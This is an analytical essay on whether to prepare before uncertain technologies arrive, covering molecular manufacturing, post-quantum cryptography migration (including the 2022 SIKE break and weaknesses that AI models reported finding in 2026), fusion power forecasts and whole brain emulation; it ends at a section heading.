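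The five largely agreed that, unless a government developed the technology in secret, a close observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities. GiveWell judged that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk and that policy research might be better left until experts agreed that it was feasible. These points support waiting to work on the risks until warning signs appear. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours likewise thought that low investment made the problem less urgent. The case for waiting rests on four premises: that there would be visible precursors, that nobody would succeed in secret, that someone would be watching, and that the warning would leave enough time to prepare.

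There is a fairly strong case that molecular manufacturing would have visible precursors. Drexler said observers could track the stiffness of nanostructures, the number of moving parts in molecular machines and the size of the lattices from which researchers build intricate materials. A nanofactory needs many different parts that work together, so it is harder to stumble on than a superconductor, which is a single substance. Luck can still speed up progress, as it did with DNA origami, a method of folding DNA into chosen shapes that Marblestone calls a serendipitous discovery. To give useful warning, the signs would also have to appear well before the first nanofactory. At Drexler's target of doubling every 10,000 seconds, a kilogram of machinery would become a million tonnes in about three and a half days if energy and materials held out.

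Phoenix doubted that outsiders would notice a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. Phoenix thought a government could avoid leaving such a clue by hiring competent scientists who were not famous. Marblestone replied that gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time would be noticeable, and that a closed project would miss the lucky discoveries that come from open research. In 2014 Drexler called a secret project implausible "in the present climate". That premise needs rechecking whenever governments become more interested.

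The assumption that someone is watching for progress toward molecular manufacturing looked weak even in 2022. Ben Snodin, who studied the subject full-time for about nine months, estimated that year that the Foresight Institute devoted between 0.2 and 0.6 of a full-time post to nanotechnology strategy, and effective altruists at most half a post. Many scientists follow work on proteins or microscopes closely, but Snodin's impression was that most of them had never heard of atomically precise manufacturing, so they might see each advance without recognizing what it was leading to.

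One of GiveWell's unanswered questions was how much lead time there would be. If a focused programme might take ten years, its start might give at most ten years' warning. The treaty banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997, 17 years after formal talks began. Building safety features into the factories might take less time than a treaty, and Drexler suggests designing the factories to make only a narrow range of products.

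### Whether a 1–2% chance justifies two or three people

Snodin also expected a long warning, which he thought counted in favour of waiting. But he still recommended that two or three people each be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years. They could, for example, list warning signs or work out what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032.

His 1–2% guess for 2040 applies only if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, does not come first. He called the number "very made up and not stable". His other guesses show how much it depends on progress speeding up. He thought researchers had made about 10% of the progress needed in 35 years, and at that pace the rest would take more than 300 years. But his median arrival date was 2110, if the technology is feasible at all.

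An illustrative calculation shows what the 1–2% can support. Suppose one and a half full-time researchers cost $300,000 a year, or $5.4 million over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040. Take a 1.5% chance of arrival and Snodin's 70% chance that such an early arrival would have very dramatic effects. Suppose also that half of those effects would be harmful, with damage of $1 trillion. The expected damage is

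0.015 × 0.7 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $5.25 billion

and the researchers would be worth their cost if they prevented about 0.1% of it. One critic of Snodin's estimate thought the true chance was below one in 10,000, because researchers would need several breakthroughs in a row and had little commercial reason to pursue them. At one in 10,000, the expected damage falls to $35 million, and the same researchers would have to prevent about 15% of it.

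Snodin's conclusion therefore depends on both his number and the assumption that work done now would prevent some harm that later work couldn't. He offers two reasons for this assumption: some of the thinking has to happen in sequence, and the first people in a field may have more influence over it. But he admits that tangible interventions are "notably absent right now", and that publicity could speed up a technology he thinks nobody should speed up. For someone equally suited to each, he would rank this work slightly below research on AI safety, AI governance or biological risks.

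A better argument for his recommendation starts from his point about fast progress. If the technology arrives by 2040, development must have gone surprisingly quickly, so the long warning that justifies waiting is least likely in the cases that make up the 1–2%. This supports paying a few people to watch for progress and keep a plan ready, but gives less support to detailed policy research on machines that nobody knows how to build.

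### The field in 2026

Nobody has announced a nanofactory. In 2022 Snodin thought that techniques for moving atoms with microscopes had improved little since 1989. Snodin also thought that nobody had yet demonstrated the probable first step on the soft route, using protein structures to position molecules for assembly. Protein science has moved much faster. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on designing new proteins and on predicting protein structures with AI. Better proteins give the soft route better starting materials, but designing a protein that folds into a chosen shape is still a long way from making a machine that builds things.

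Fewer people may now be following molecular manufacturing. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which advertised for nanotechnology researchers in 2020 and employed Snodin during much of his work, closed in 2024. Drexler had turned mainly to AI before then.

AI may also weaken the argument for waiting, because the five people GiveWell consulted were thinking of research at human speed. Snodin estimated a 3% chance that transformative AI would arrive and then lead to advanced nanotechnology by 2040. He multiplied a 16% chance of such AI by then, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that the AI would deliver it in time. Raising the 16% to 60% and keeping the other numbers would give 12%.

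The weakest of those numbers is the 40%. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) points out that people often assume advanced AI would produce molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, but that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the task is. It finds rapid improvement in AI plausible but questions the step from very capable AI to a particular machine. It proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimate the time and resources required.

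Suppose a ten-year programme consists of five years of thinking and five years of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments, the programme still takes just over five years. If AI also makes the experiments five times faster, it takes about one. A government that had counted on ten years' warning could adapt to five much more easily than to one, so it matters a great deal how much AI would speed up experiments, and nobody has estimated this carefully.

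Epoch AI responds to the objection that no one can model a superintelligence by asking instead whether a billion AIs as good as human experts could build the technology in a few years. If they could, smarter ones could too. If they probably couldn't, the estimate would at least show which further abilities matter. Epoch AI also cites Tsiolkovsky, whose calculations came 41 years before a rocket reached space, and acknowledges that it chose a successful example. His example shows that careful engineering analysis can establish what is possible long before anyone builds it, but it doesn't help predict when someone will.

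### Twenty quiet years

So far the decision to wait has turned out well. The intelligence agencies missed nothing by declining to fund assemblers in 2005, and Marblestone's 2014 forecast for the next ten years came true. Early policy work would probably have gone out of date, much as Szilard's patent did.

But the years without a breakthrough are weak evidence that the risk was low. Twenty such years had a probability of 98% if the chance of a breakthrough was 0.1% a year, and 82% if it was 1% a year, which favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.2. The slow progress of the microscopes is stronger evidence, because it concerns steps that a nanofactory built by that route would need, but few people were trying during that period. Those years also haven't tested the claim that an observer would get a long warning, because no breakthrough has occurred.

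Waiting also did little to settle whether the technology was feasible. The committee could not tell in 2006, and planners today are not much better placed, partly because so few of the experiments it wanted took place. Jones told GiveWell that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably be enough to make progress. One reasonable objection to funding such experiments is that they might have brought a dangerous technology closer. That objection doesn't apply to keeping a regular record of the stiffness, moving parts and lattice sizes that Drexler listed, which would take a fraction of one person's time.

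## Codebreaking and the case for preparing before the date is known

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break modern encryption, and expert estimates of when someone will differ by more than a decade. But governments and technology companies are already replacing the encryption that such a machine would break, whereas most planners set molecular manufacturing aside. Replacing encryption takes years, and an attacker can record messages today and read them after the breakthrough.

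### Two ways to break a cipher

Two computers that have never been in contact can use public-key encryption to agree on a secret over a line that others can tap. The encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, a website's owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but reading the message requires the two primes. In RSA-2048, the product is 2,048 binary digits long, or 617 decimal digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best attack by ordinary computers at about 2¹¹² operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 160 million years.

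Many websites, phones and cryptocurrencies use elliptic curves instead. These depend on a different calculation and need much shorter keys, usually 256 bits. Both systems can also produce digital signatures, which prove that a web page or software update comes from its claimed source.

Nobody has proved that either calculation is hard to reverse. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts have failed, but as unsolved conjectures show, a long period without success proves little. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer reverse both calculations quickly. Outsiders can track progress on the hardware this requires, at least in laboratories that publish. But someone could also find a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers, and with no new hardware to track, there might be no sign of it beforehand.

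### SIKE, July 2022

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for ciphers that would resist quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 it named four winners and kept four other candidates for a further round. One of those remaining candidates, SIKE, was based on a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. The best general attacks on SIKE took exponential time, so a moderately longer key would have protected it against any likely improvement in computers.

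Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes how they took about an hour to recover the key of a version meant to meet NIST's lowest security level. They used one core of an old six-core Intel chip, according to Communications of the ACM. The three stronger versions took about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that their program took under five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

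The attack drew on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed the method behind SIKE. The cipher had therefore been weak from the start, but nobody had connected the theorem to it. Tracking faster chips or better quantum computers would have given no warning. Specialists did have faint signs. Castryck and Decru's 2023 conference slides list earlier attacks that worked on unusual versions of the scheme or when someone misused it. But researchers also publish partial attacks on many ciphers that survive.

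SIKE was the second candidate broken that year, as SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour* notes. In February, Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, had broken a signature scheme called Rainbow. So at least two of the fifteen candidates in the competition's third round were broken within six months of each other, after years of expert review. Both were much younger than RSA, and the competition's four winners use different mathematics, but anyone replacing an old cipher still has to allow for the chance that the new one is weaker.

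### The shrinking quantum computer

A quantum computer uses qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits are error-prone, so designers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 therefore depend on the algorithm, the error correction and the assumed hardware.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. It combines techniques from nine earlier papers to cut the product of machine size and running time to about a hundredth of comparable estimates. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowers the qubit estimate to less than a million while assuming the same kind of hardware. The new design does much of its arithmetic approximately and needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead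 of about 6,200, but it performs more than twice as many of the most resource-intensive operations and takes days instead of hours.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each linked to its neighbours |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | The same |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Superconducting qubits with more and longer links |
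| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits, assumed to be free of one of the two main types of error |

The two estimates from 2026 assume hardware that is harder to build, so they don't simply continue the earlier trend. The February figure, from *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), relies on a more compact form of error correction. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that the design needs ten links per qubit and that nobody has thoroughly simulated its error correction. It describes a conventional machine with half a million qubits, enough to break 256-bit elliptic curves, as a better understood and probably more feasible goal. The October figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) reduces the number of operations and cites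 a March paper by Madelyn Cain and colleagues that puts the minimum for running Shor's algorithm at about 10,000 atomic qubits.

Estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 fell in steps as researchers found better algorithms and better ways to correct errors. Gidney's 2025 paper cut the required size by a factor of twenty without any improvement in hardware. Laboratories that doubled the size of their machines every two years would need more than eight years to close the gap by as much. AI may bring more such steps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, a paper published on 23 November 2026 used AI to make the attack on RSA-2048 more efficient.

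Today's devices have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. Qubit count alone is a poor measure of progress, because a useful machine also needs low error rates, fast operations and good links between qubits. A quantum computer that breaks RSA would still come with more warning than the attack on SIKE did, but anyone watching for one has to follow progress in algorithms as well as hardware.

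### Mosca's inequality

Suppose a hospital needs eight years to replace its encryption, and its records have to stay secret for ten. The last record it sends under the old system leaves in year eight and must stay secret until year eighteen. If someone breaks the old system in year fifteen, anyone who kept a copy can read that record three years too early. Call the years of secrecy X, the years of migration Y and the years until a break Z. There is a problem if

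X + Y > Z

The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that organisations must switch to quantum-resistant encryption before a quantum computer can break their current encryption, and earlier still if their data must stay secret for a long time. This condition is known as Mosca's inequality. Security agencies call the threat "harvest now, decrypt later", because attackers can collect encrypted data today and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer.

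Nobody knows Z, so Mosca also offered odds. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* quotes his April 2015 forecast of a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key cipher by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. Those odds imply a hazard rate of about 1.4% a year up to 2026 and about 10% a year after that. A rising rate fits a technology with known steps. The lack of a publicly known quantum break so far is only weak evidence about the quality of the forecast, since Mosca gave that outcome an 86% chance.

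With an unknown date, the question becomes how likely a break is within X + Y years. If the hazard rate is h every year, as in the simplest model for conjectures, the chance is

1 − (1 − h)^(X + Y)

For the hospital, X + Y is 18 years. With an illustrative hazard of 3% a year, its exposure is 1 − (0.97)^18, or about 42%. This is the chance that at least some records become readable too early, not the share of records that would. A record sent today is at risk for only ten years, so its chance of becoming readable too early is about 26%.

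| Situation | Years at risk | Exposure at 1% a year | Exposure at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets, migration starts now | 18 | 17% | 42% |
| Secrets, migration starts in five years | 23 | 21% | 50% |
| Secrets, migration starts now and takes only three years | 13 | 12% | 33% |
| Website signatures, migration starts now | 8 | 8% | 22% |

A website's signature only has to resist forgery while people still rely on it, so X is zero and the exposure is lower. The hazard rate should cover both quantum computers and mathematical attacks. A constant rate suits mathematical attacks better, because known steps remain in developing a quantum computer that can break codes. People can therefore disagree about the size of the risk, but they can see without agreeing on a date that an organisation with long-lived secrets and a slow migration is badly exposed.

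### Migration without an agreed date

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets computers agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives the mainstream estimate that a codebreaking quantum computer is five to twenty years away, but governments have set deadlines despite this uncertainty. A June 2026 executive order requires the most important American federal systems to adopt post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The target for all federal systems is 2035, after which NIST's rules will prohibit the old methods.

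Other deadlines are similar. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to complete their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have set themselves a target of 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. These dates are ambitious because NIST found that earlier migrations took 10 to 20 years, as Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports. At that pace, the current migration would end between 2034 and 2044.

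Many organisations protect themselves against another break like SIKE's by running an old and a new scheme together. NIST compares this hybrid approach to putting two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). If the old scheme has a 42% chance of failing over the period, the new one has a 10% chance, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 4%. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real browser traffic in 2019, but they paired it with an elliptic-curve scheme, so the 2022 attack alone could not expose that traffic.

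Organisations can also build systems whose ciphers they can swap without rebuilding everything else, which specialists call crypto-agility. This reduces Y for every future break, whatever causes it. It is difficult because many applications and devices come with their own encryption and have to be updated separately, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains. Some devices cannot be updated at all.

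In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating the American government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. There is no comparable figure for the whole economy. The new schemes also use more data. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and opening a web page usually involves several signatures.

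Progress has been uneven. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* describes a December 2026 test of 40 well-known websites, in which 37 used post-quantum key agreement and none used post-quantum signatures. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits American agencies for Congress, found that the agencies had not prepared adequately and that some had not even identified all their vulnerable systems.

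### The weaknesses AI found in 2026

Almost all of this planning assumed that the attacker would have a quantum computer, but in 2026 AI systems began to find mathematical weaknesses. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that in July Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. In late October researchers in Bochum, Germany, built on the AI disproof of the exponential time hypothesis to find an attack on elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers and whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* points out that they did not say how much computation the attack would need against the 256-bit keys in everyday use.

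On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems involving lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on related problems. A newly formed group of 21 cryptographers assessed the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the key sizes in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. But it shows that scaling up the standards in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects the attack to improve.

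Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of American national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting ciphers in use. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic explained that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. Like SIKE's, these weaknesses had always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding their methods.

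Neither the companies nor the NSA named the weakened ciphers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that an attack that runs on ordinary computers had weakened 256-bit elliptic curves. The NSA asked operators to look for those curves but not for RSA, and it mentioned no advance in quantum hardware. The inference is plausible but not certain, because the NSA stopped recommending one of these curves, P-256, in 2015 without any confirmed attack.

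Google's response fits the same reading. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), its security team says that on 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' identities) that use P-256 keys. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with such a key.

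*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) considers an unconfirmed rumour of an attack that cuts the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85. If the rumour is true, breaking one key becomes trillions of times easier but would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. The attack would therefore threaten governments and large cryptocurrency holdings long before it threatened ordinary shoppers.

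Outsiders had only about a week of rumours before the NSA's advisory, though the companies and the government had known for longer. The years spent preparing for quantum computers still helped. Standards already existed, most large websites used one of them for key agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic could bring their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If NIST had waited for an agreed date before starting its competition, there might have been no standards to migrate to.

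But the preparations were in the wrong order for this threat. Planners had left signatures until last because a quantum computer can't forge them before it is built. An attacker with an ordinary computer could forge them as soon as the attack became practical, and then pose as a bank or send out a false software update. Replacing signatures is also slower, because a device that still trusts an old key can be fooled even after everyone else has stopped using that key.

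### Whether the spending is premature

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that quantum computing is "far from being a reality" and that there is plenty of time to migrate. Knodel also points out that cryptographers routinely plan for their ciphers to fail, so a mathematical breakthrough need not cause panic. Whether there is plenty of time depends on how long migration takes and how long the data must stay secret. Within the mainstream range of five to twenty years, only the arrival of a quantum computer in the last two would give the hospital the eighteen years it needs. Knodel's view is much easier to defend for data that loses its value within weeks.

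Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-security company Ledger, went further, declaring in late November that no mathematical attack on an ordinary computer would break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes people use, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). The NSA published its advisory within days. Nobody has publicly broken such a key, so he may yet be right, but he could not have known what the companies had already found.

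Another objection is that criminals hardly ever attack ciphers, because it is easier to exploit flawed software and stolen passwords. Valsorda, who wants organisations to migrate urgently, concedes that flaws which let attackers run their own code on a machine might still matter more. The usual reply, given in Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing*, is that a company can patch a software bug once someone finds it but can't quickly fix a broken cipher unless a replacement is ready. A security team with a small budget could reasonably fix its known bugs first and still list where it uses encryption, since it would need that list in an emergency.

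The lattice result gives people a better reason to hesitate, because they might pay for a migration and then have to repeat it. The cryptographers' review group answers that organisations that delay would remain on older systems, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. It recommends hybrids and the highest security level each application can support, and wants NIST to standardise ciphers based on more varied mathematics.

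We can roughly calculate how much harm would justify starting early. Spending the White House's $7.1 billion five years sooner costs about $1 billion in interest, at 3% a year. With the illustrative hazard of 3%, starting now instead of in five years lowers the exposure from 50% to 42%. Starting early is then worth the money if a break would do more than about $12 billion of harm. With a hazard of 1%, the threshold is about $24 billion. Having to repeat part of the migration would raise both thresholds, but leaked medical records, military secrets and forged software updates across a whole government could plausibly do more harm than that.

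## Fusion power and whole brain emulation, two technologies with a visible path

Experts can list what a codebreaking quantum computer still needs, yet the mainstream estimate is that one will arrive in anywhere from five to twenty years. Physicists have had a similar list for fusion power since the 1950s, and whole brain emulation has had one since 2008. Fusion forecasts go back far enough to check whether a visible path makes the arrival date predictable.

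### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest reaction to use joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice requires heating the fuel to well over 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma must also be dense enough and hold its heat long enough for fusion to replace the heat that leaks away.

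In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how these requirements trade off against each other. In the form physicists now use, a deuterium-tritium plasma can keep itself hot if

n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in thousands of electron volts, and τ is the confinement time, a measure in seconds of how slowly the plasma loses heat. A reactor that holds its plasma with magnets might have 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is about 250,000 times thinner than air, at 14,000 electron volts, or roughly 160 million °C. It would then need a confinement time of about two seconds. A laser reactor crushes a pellet to an enormous density instead, and needs only a fraction of a billionth of a second.

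Physicists also track energy gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.67.

From around 1970 to the late 1990s, experimenters raised the product of density, temperature and confinement time roughly ten-thousandfold. The Japanese machine JT-60U reached about half of what a self-heating plasma needs. The next step required a much bigger and more expensive machine, and for the following 25 years nobody using magnets clearly beat that record. An observer who extended the earlier trend would have expected researchers to double the product again by about 2000.

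### Fusion forecasts and what became of them

The first famous announcement of controlled fusion came in March 1951, when the Argentine president Juan Perón declared that his country had produced it. He cancelled the programme a year later after the results turned out to be fraudulent, according to the review journal Inference. *Your Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that by the 1970s physicists knew fusion power was possible but very hard.

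Takeda, Keeley and Managi collected 45 published statements about how far off fusion was and fitted curves to them in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023). The typical predicted wait for a first plant to feed the grid was 19.3 years in about 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. They conclude that the joke about fusion always being thirty years away is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

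Their figures look less encouraging as calendar dates. Adding each wait to its year gives 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date moved almost thirty years later over two decades, then stayed the same for one. Good forecasters would produce a stable date, but ten years of stability after such a large shift is weak evidence that forecasters have become good. The data are also rough. Takeda and colleagues counted one writer's remark that fusion had been fifty years away "since I was a boy" as a forecast of fifty years, and did the same with a book that mentioned the fifty-year joke to reject it.

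Their review tracks expectations without assessing their accuracy, but the dates given in several of its statements have now passed. Two other forecasts can be added. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 prediction by the physicist David Rose. Long Now, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, recalls a 2010 talk by Ed Moses, then director of America's main laser fusion laboratory.

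| Forecast | What it predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Rose, 1968 | Fusion on the grid between about 1993 and 2003 | Missed |
| Committee led by John Holdren, 1989 | Large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, and probably after 2030 | Held so far |
| Article in *Physics World*, 2000 | A first plant at least 25 years away | Held |
| History of the American programme, 2005 | A target of 2025 for a working demonstration plant | Missed |
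| Article in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, 2006 | Commercial fusion at least 20 years away | Held |
| Ed Moses, 2010 | Clean fusion power "this decade" | Missed |
| Article in *Journal of Fusion Energy*, 2016 | Commercial electricity probably 10 years away | Missed |

Every target or best guess in the table failed, and every "at least" forecast held. Seven statements are a small, unsystematic sample, and an "at least" forecast is hard to get wrong because only an early arrival can refute it. Repeating "at least one more year" every year since 1950 would have been correct each time but uninformative. Still, the forecasters who said "at least" successfully used the list of missing steps to say what would not happen soon, while those who used it to name a date were too early by years or decades.

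ITER, the large international reactor under construction in southern France, has been delayed repeatedly despite having a detailed engineering schedule. When its members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to start operating it in 2016. Managers revised the date to 2019, then to 2025, and in 2024 to 2034, so the start was nine or ten years away each time. (The latest delay is somewhat less bad than it looks, because the 2034 plan is to start with a more complete machine.) Experiments with deuterium and tritium, due in 2027 under the 2010 schedule, are now due in 2039. The estimated construction cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. The goal is still to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, and most of the builders' tasks are also unchanged.

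Low funding explains part of fusion's delay. In 1976 American planners projected schedules for several budgets. The largest would produce a demonstration plant by about 1990, and the smallest might never produce one. From the 1980s, actual spending was below even the smallest. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) observes that a study of physical feasibility shows at best what will happen if people want it to. The inventor Danny Hillis told Long Now that technology often takes surprisingly long because progress in one area competes with everything else going on in the world.

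Optimism probably explains some of the rest. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fusion* (2024), a member of the fusion community admits that optimism kept researchers going through bad times but also led them to celebrate too early. A letter-writer in Physics Today suggests this is normal for a technology in its exploratory stage, when enthusiasm can shape predictions more than facts do.

### The laser jump of 2021 and 2022

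One step on fusion's list did come suddenly. At the National Ignition Facility in California, which Moses had directed, 192 laser beams heat a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of fuel inside it. The laboratory missed its 2012 target for ignition, the point at which fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel cools. Early in 2021 its best shot released about 0.17 megajoules, less than a tenth of the laser energy. That August a shot released 1.35 megajoules, eight times as much. Attempts to repeat that shot released at most about half as much energy. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. By 2025 a single shot had released 8.6 megajoules.

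The yield jumped because fusion heats its own fuel. Each reaction produces a fast helium nucleus, which heats the surrounding fuel if the fuel is dense enough to stop it, and hotter fuel reacts faster. Far below the threshold, most of the heat escapes and a better pellet hardly changes the yield, but close to the threshold small improvements can raise it a lot. The December 2022 shot used only about 7% more laser energy than the August 2021 shot and a slightly thicker capsule, but it released more than twice as much fusion energy. Specialists could see the fuel's pressure and temperature improving for years, but someone who watched only the energy released would have had little warning.

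The jump brought a power station only a little closer. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver two. Even with 10% efficient lasers and 40% efficient turbines, a future plant would need a gain of 25 just to run itself. It would also have to fire several times a second instead of about once a day, and make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature.

Private companies are more optimistic than ITER's managers. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. But the companies' nearer targets have already begun to slip. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, of Massachusetts, had planned to run its test reactor, SPARC, in 2025. When it installed the first of the reactor's 18 main magnets in January 2026, it was aiming for 2027. Helion, in Washington state, had planned to show a net gain in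 electricity in 2024. In February 2026 it announced a plasma temperature of 150 million °C, but it had still not produced net electricity. It has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028. These delays are much shorter than ITER's, but nobody has yet delivered fusion electricity to a grid.

### The stages of brain emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap drawn up after a workshop in Oxford, divides the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulating that model on a computer. It would be enough to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours, without understanding how the brain produces thought.

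The plan works only if an emulation can ignore details below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. Most workshop participants expected to need a level between a network of firing neurons and a model that also includes the chemistry inside them. They agreed that this would require scanning the brain in blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain contains about 10²¹ such blocks, so storing one byte for each would take a billion terabytes. The physicist Richard Jones, who also doubted Drexler's route to nanofactories, argues that an emulation would have to model individual molecules and is therefore infeasible.

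| Stage in the 2008 roadmap | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Find the level of detail that matters | Unsettled |
| Make a full inventory of a small nervous system, including how its cells behave | Wiring complete for a worm and a fruit fly, behaviour of the cells incomplete |
| Automate the path from tissue to simulation | Partly done |
| Emulate part of a nervous system, such as a retina | Simplified models only |
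| Emulate a worm, then an insect or snail that can learn | Simplified models only |
| Emulate a mouse, then a larger mammal, then a human | Detailed wiring for a small piece of mouse brain |

In 1986 researchers published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons. The connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the whole fly brain with very simple model neurons, and correctly predicted several of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. In 2025 another team published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 500 million connections. A whole mouse brain has several hundred times that volume, and a human brain more than a million times.

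Neuron counts clearly measure progress in mapping brains, but extrapolating from them doesn't give a useful date for a human connectome. The largest complete connectome doubled in size about every 4.3 years between the worm's in 1986 and the adult fruit fly's in 2024. At that rate, a human connectome of 86 billion neurons would arrive in about 2107. But researchers mapped a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons, in 2023, and extrapolating the growth from the larva to the adult fly gives a date of about 2030.

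Wiring maps are also only one component of an emulation. Asimov Press adds hormones, some cells that aren't neurons, accurate modelling of neural activity, and the way activity changes the wiring, and notes that no existing model includes all of them. Even the worm, whose wiring diagram is forty years old, has no complete emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of people working on the problem at fewer than 500 worldwide. It describes the older roadmaps as outdated and reports that researchers share much of what they know only in private conversations.

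### Sandberg's simulated arrival dates

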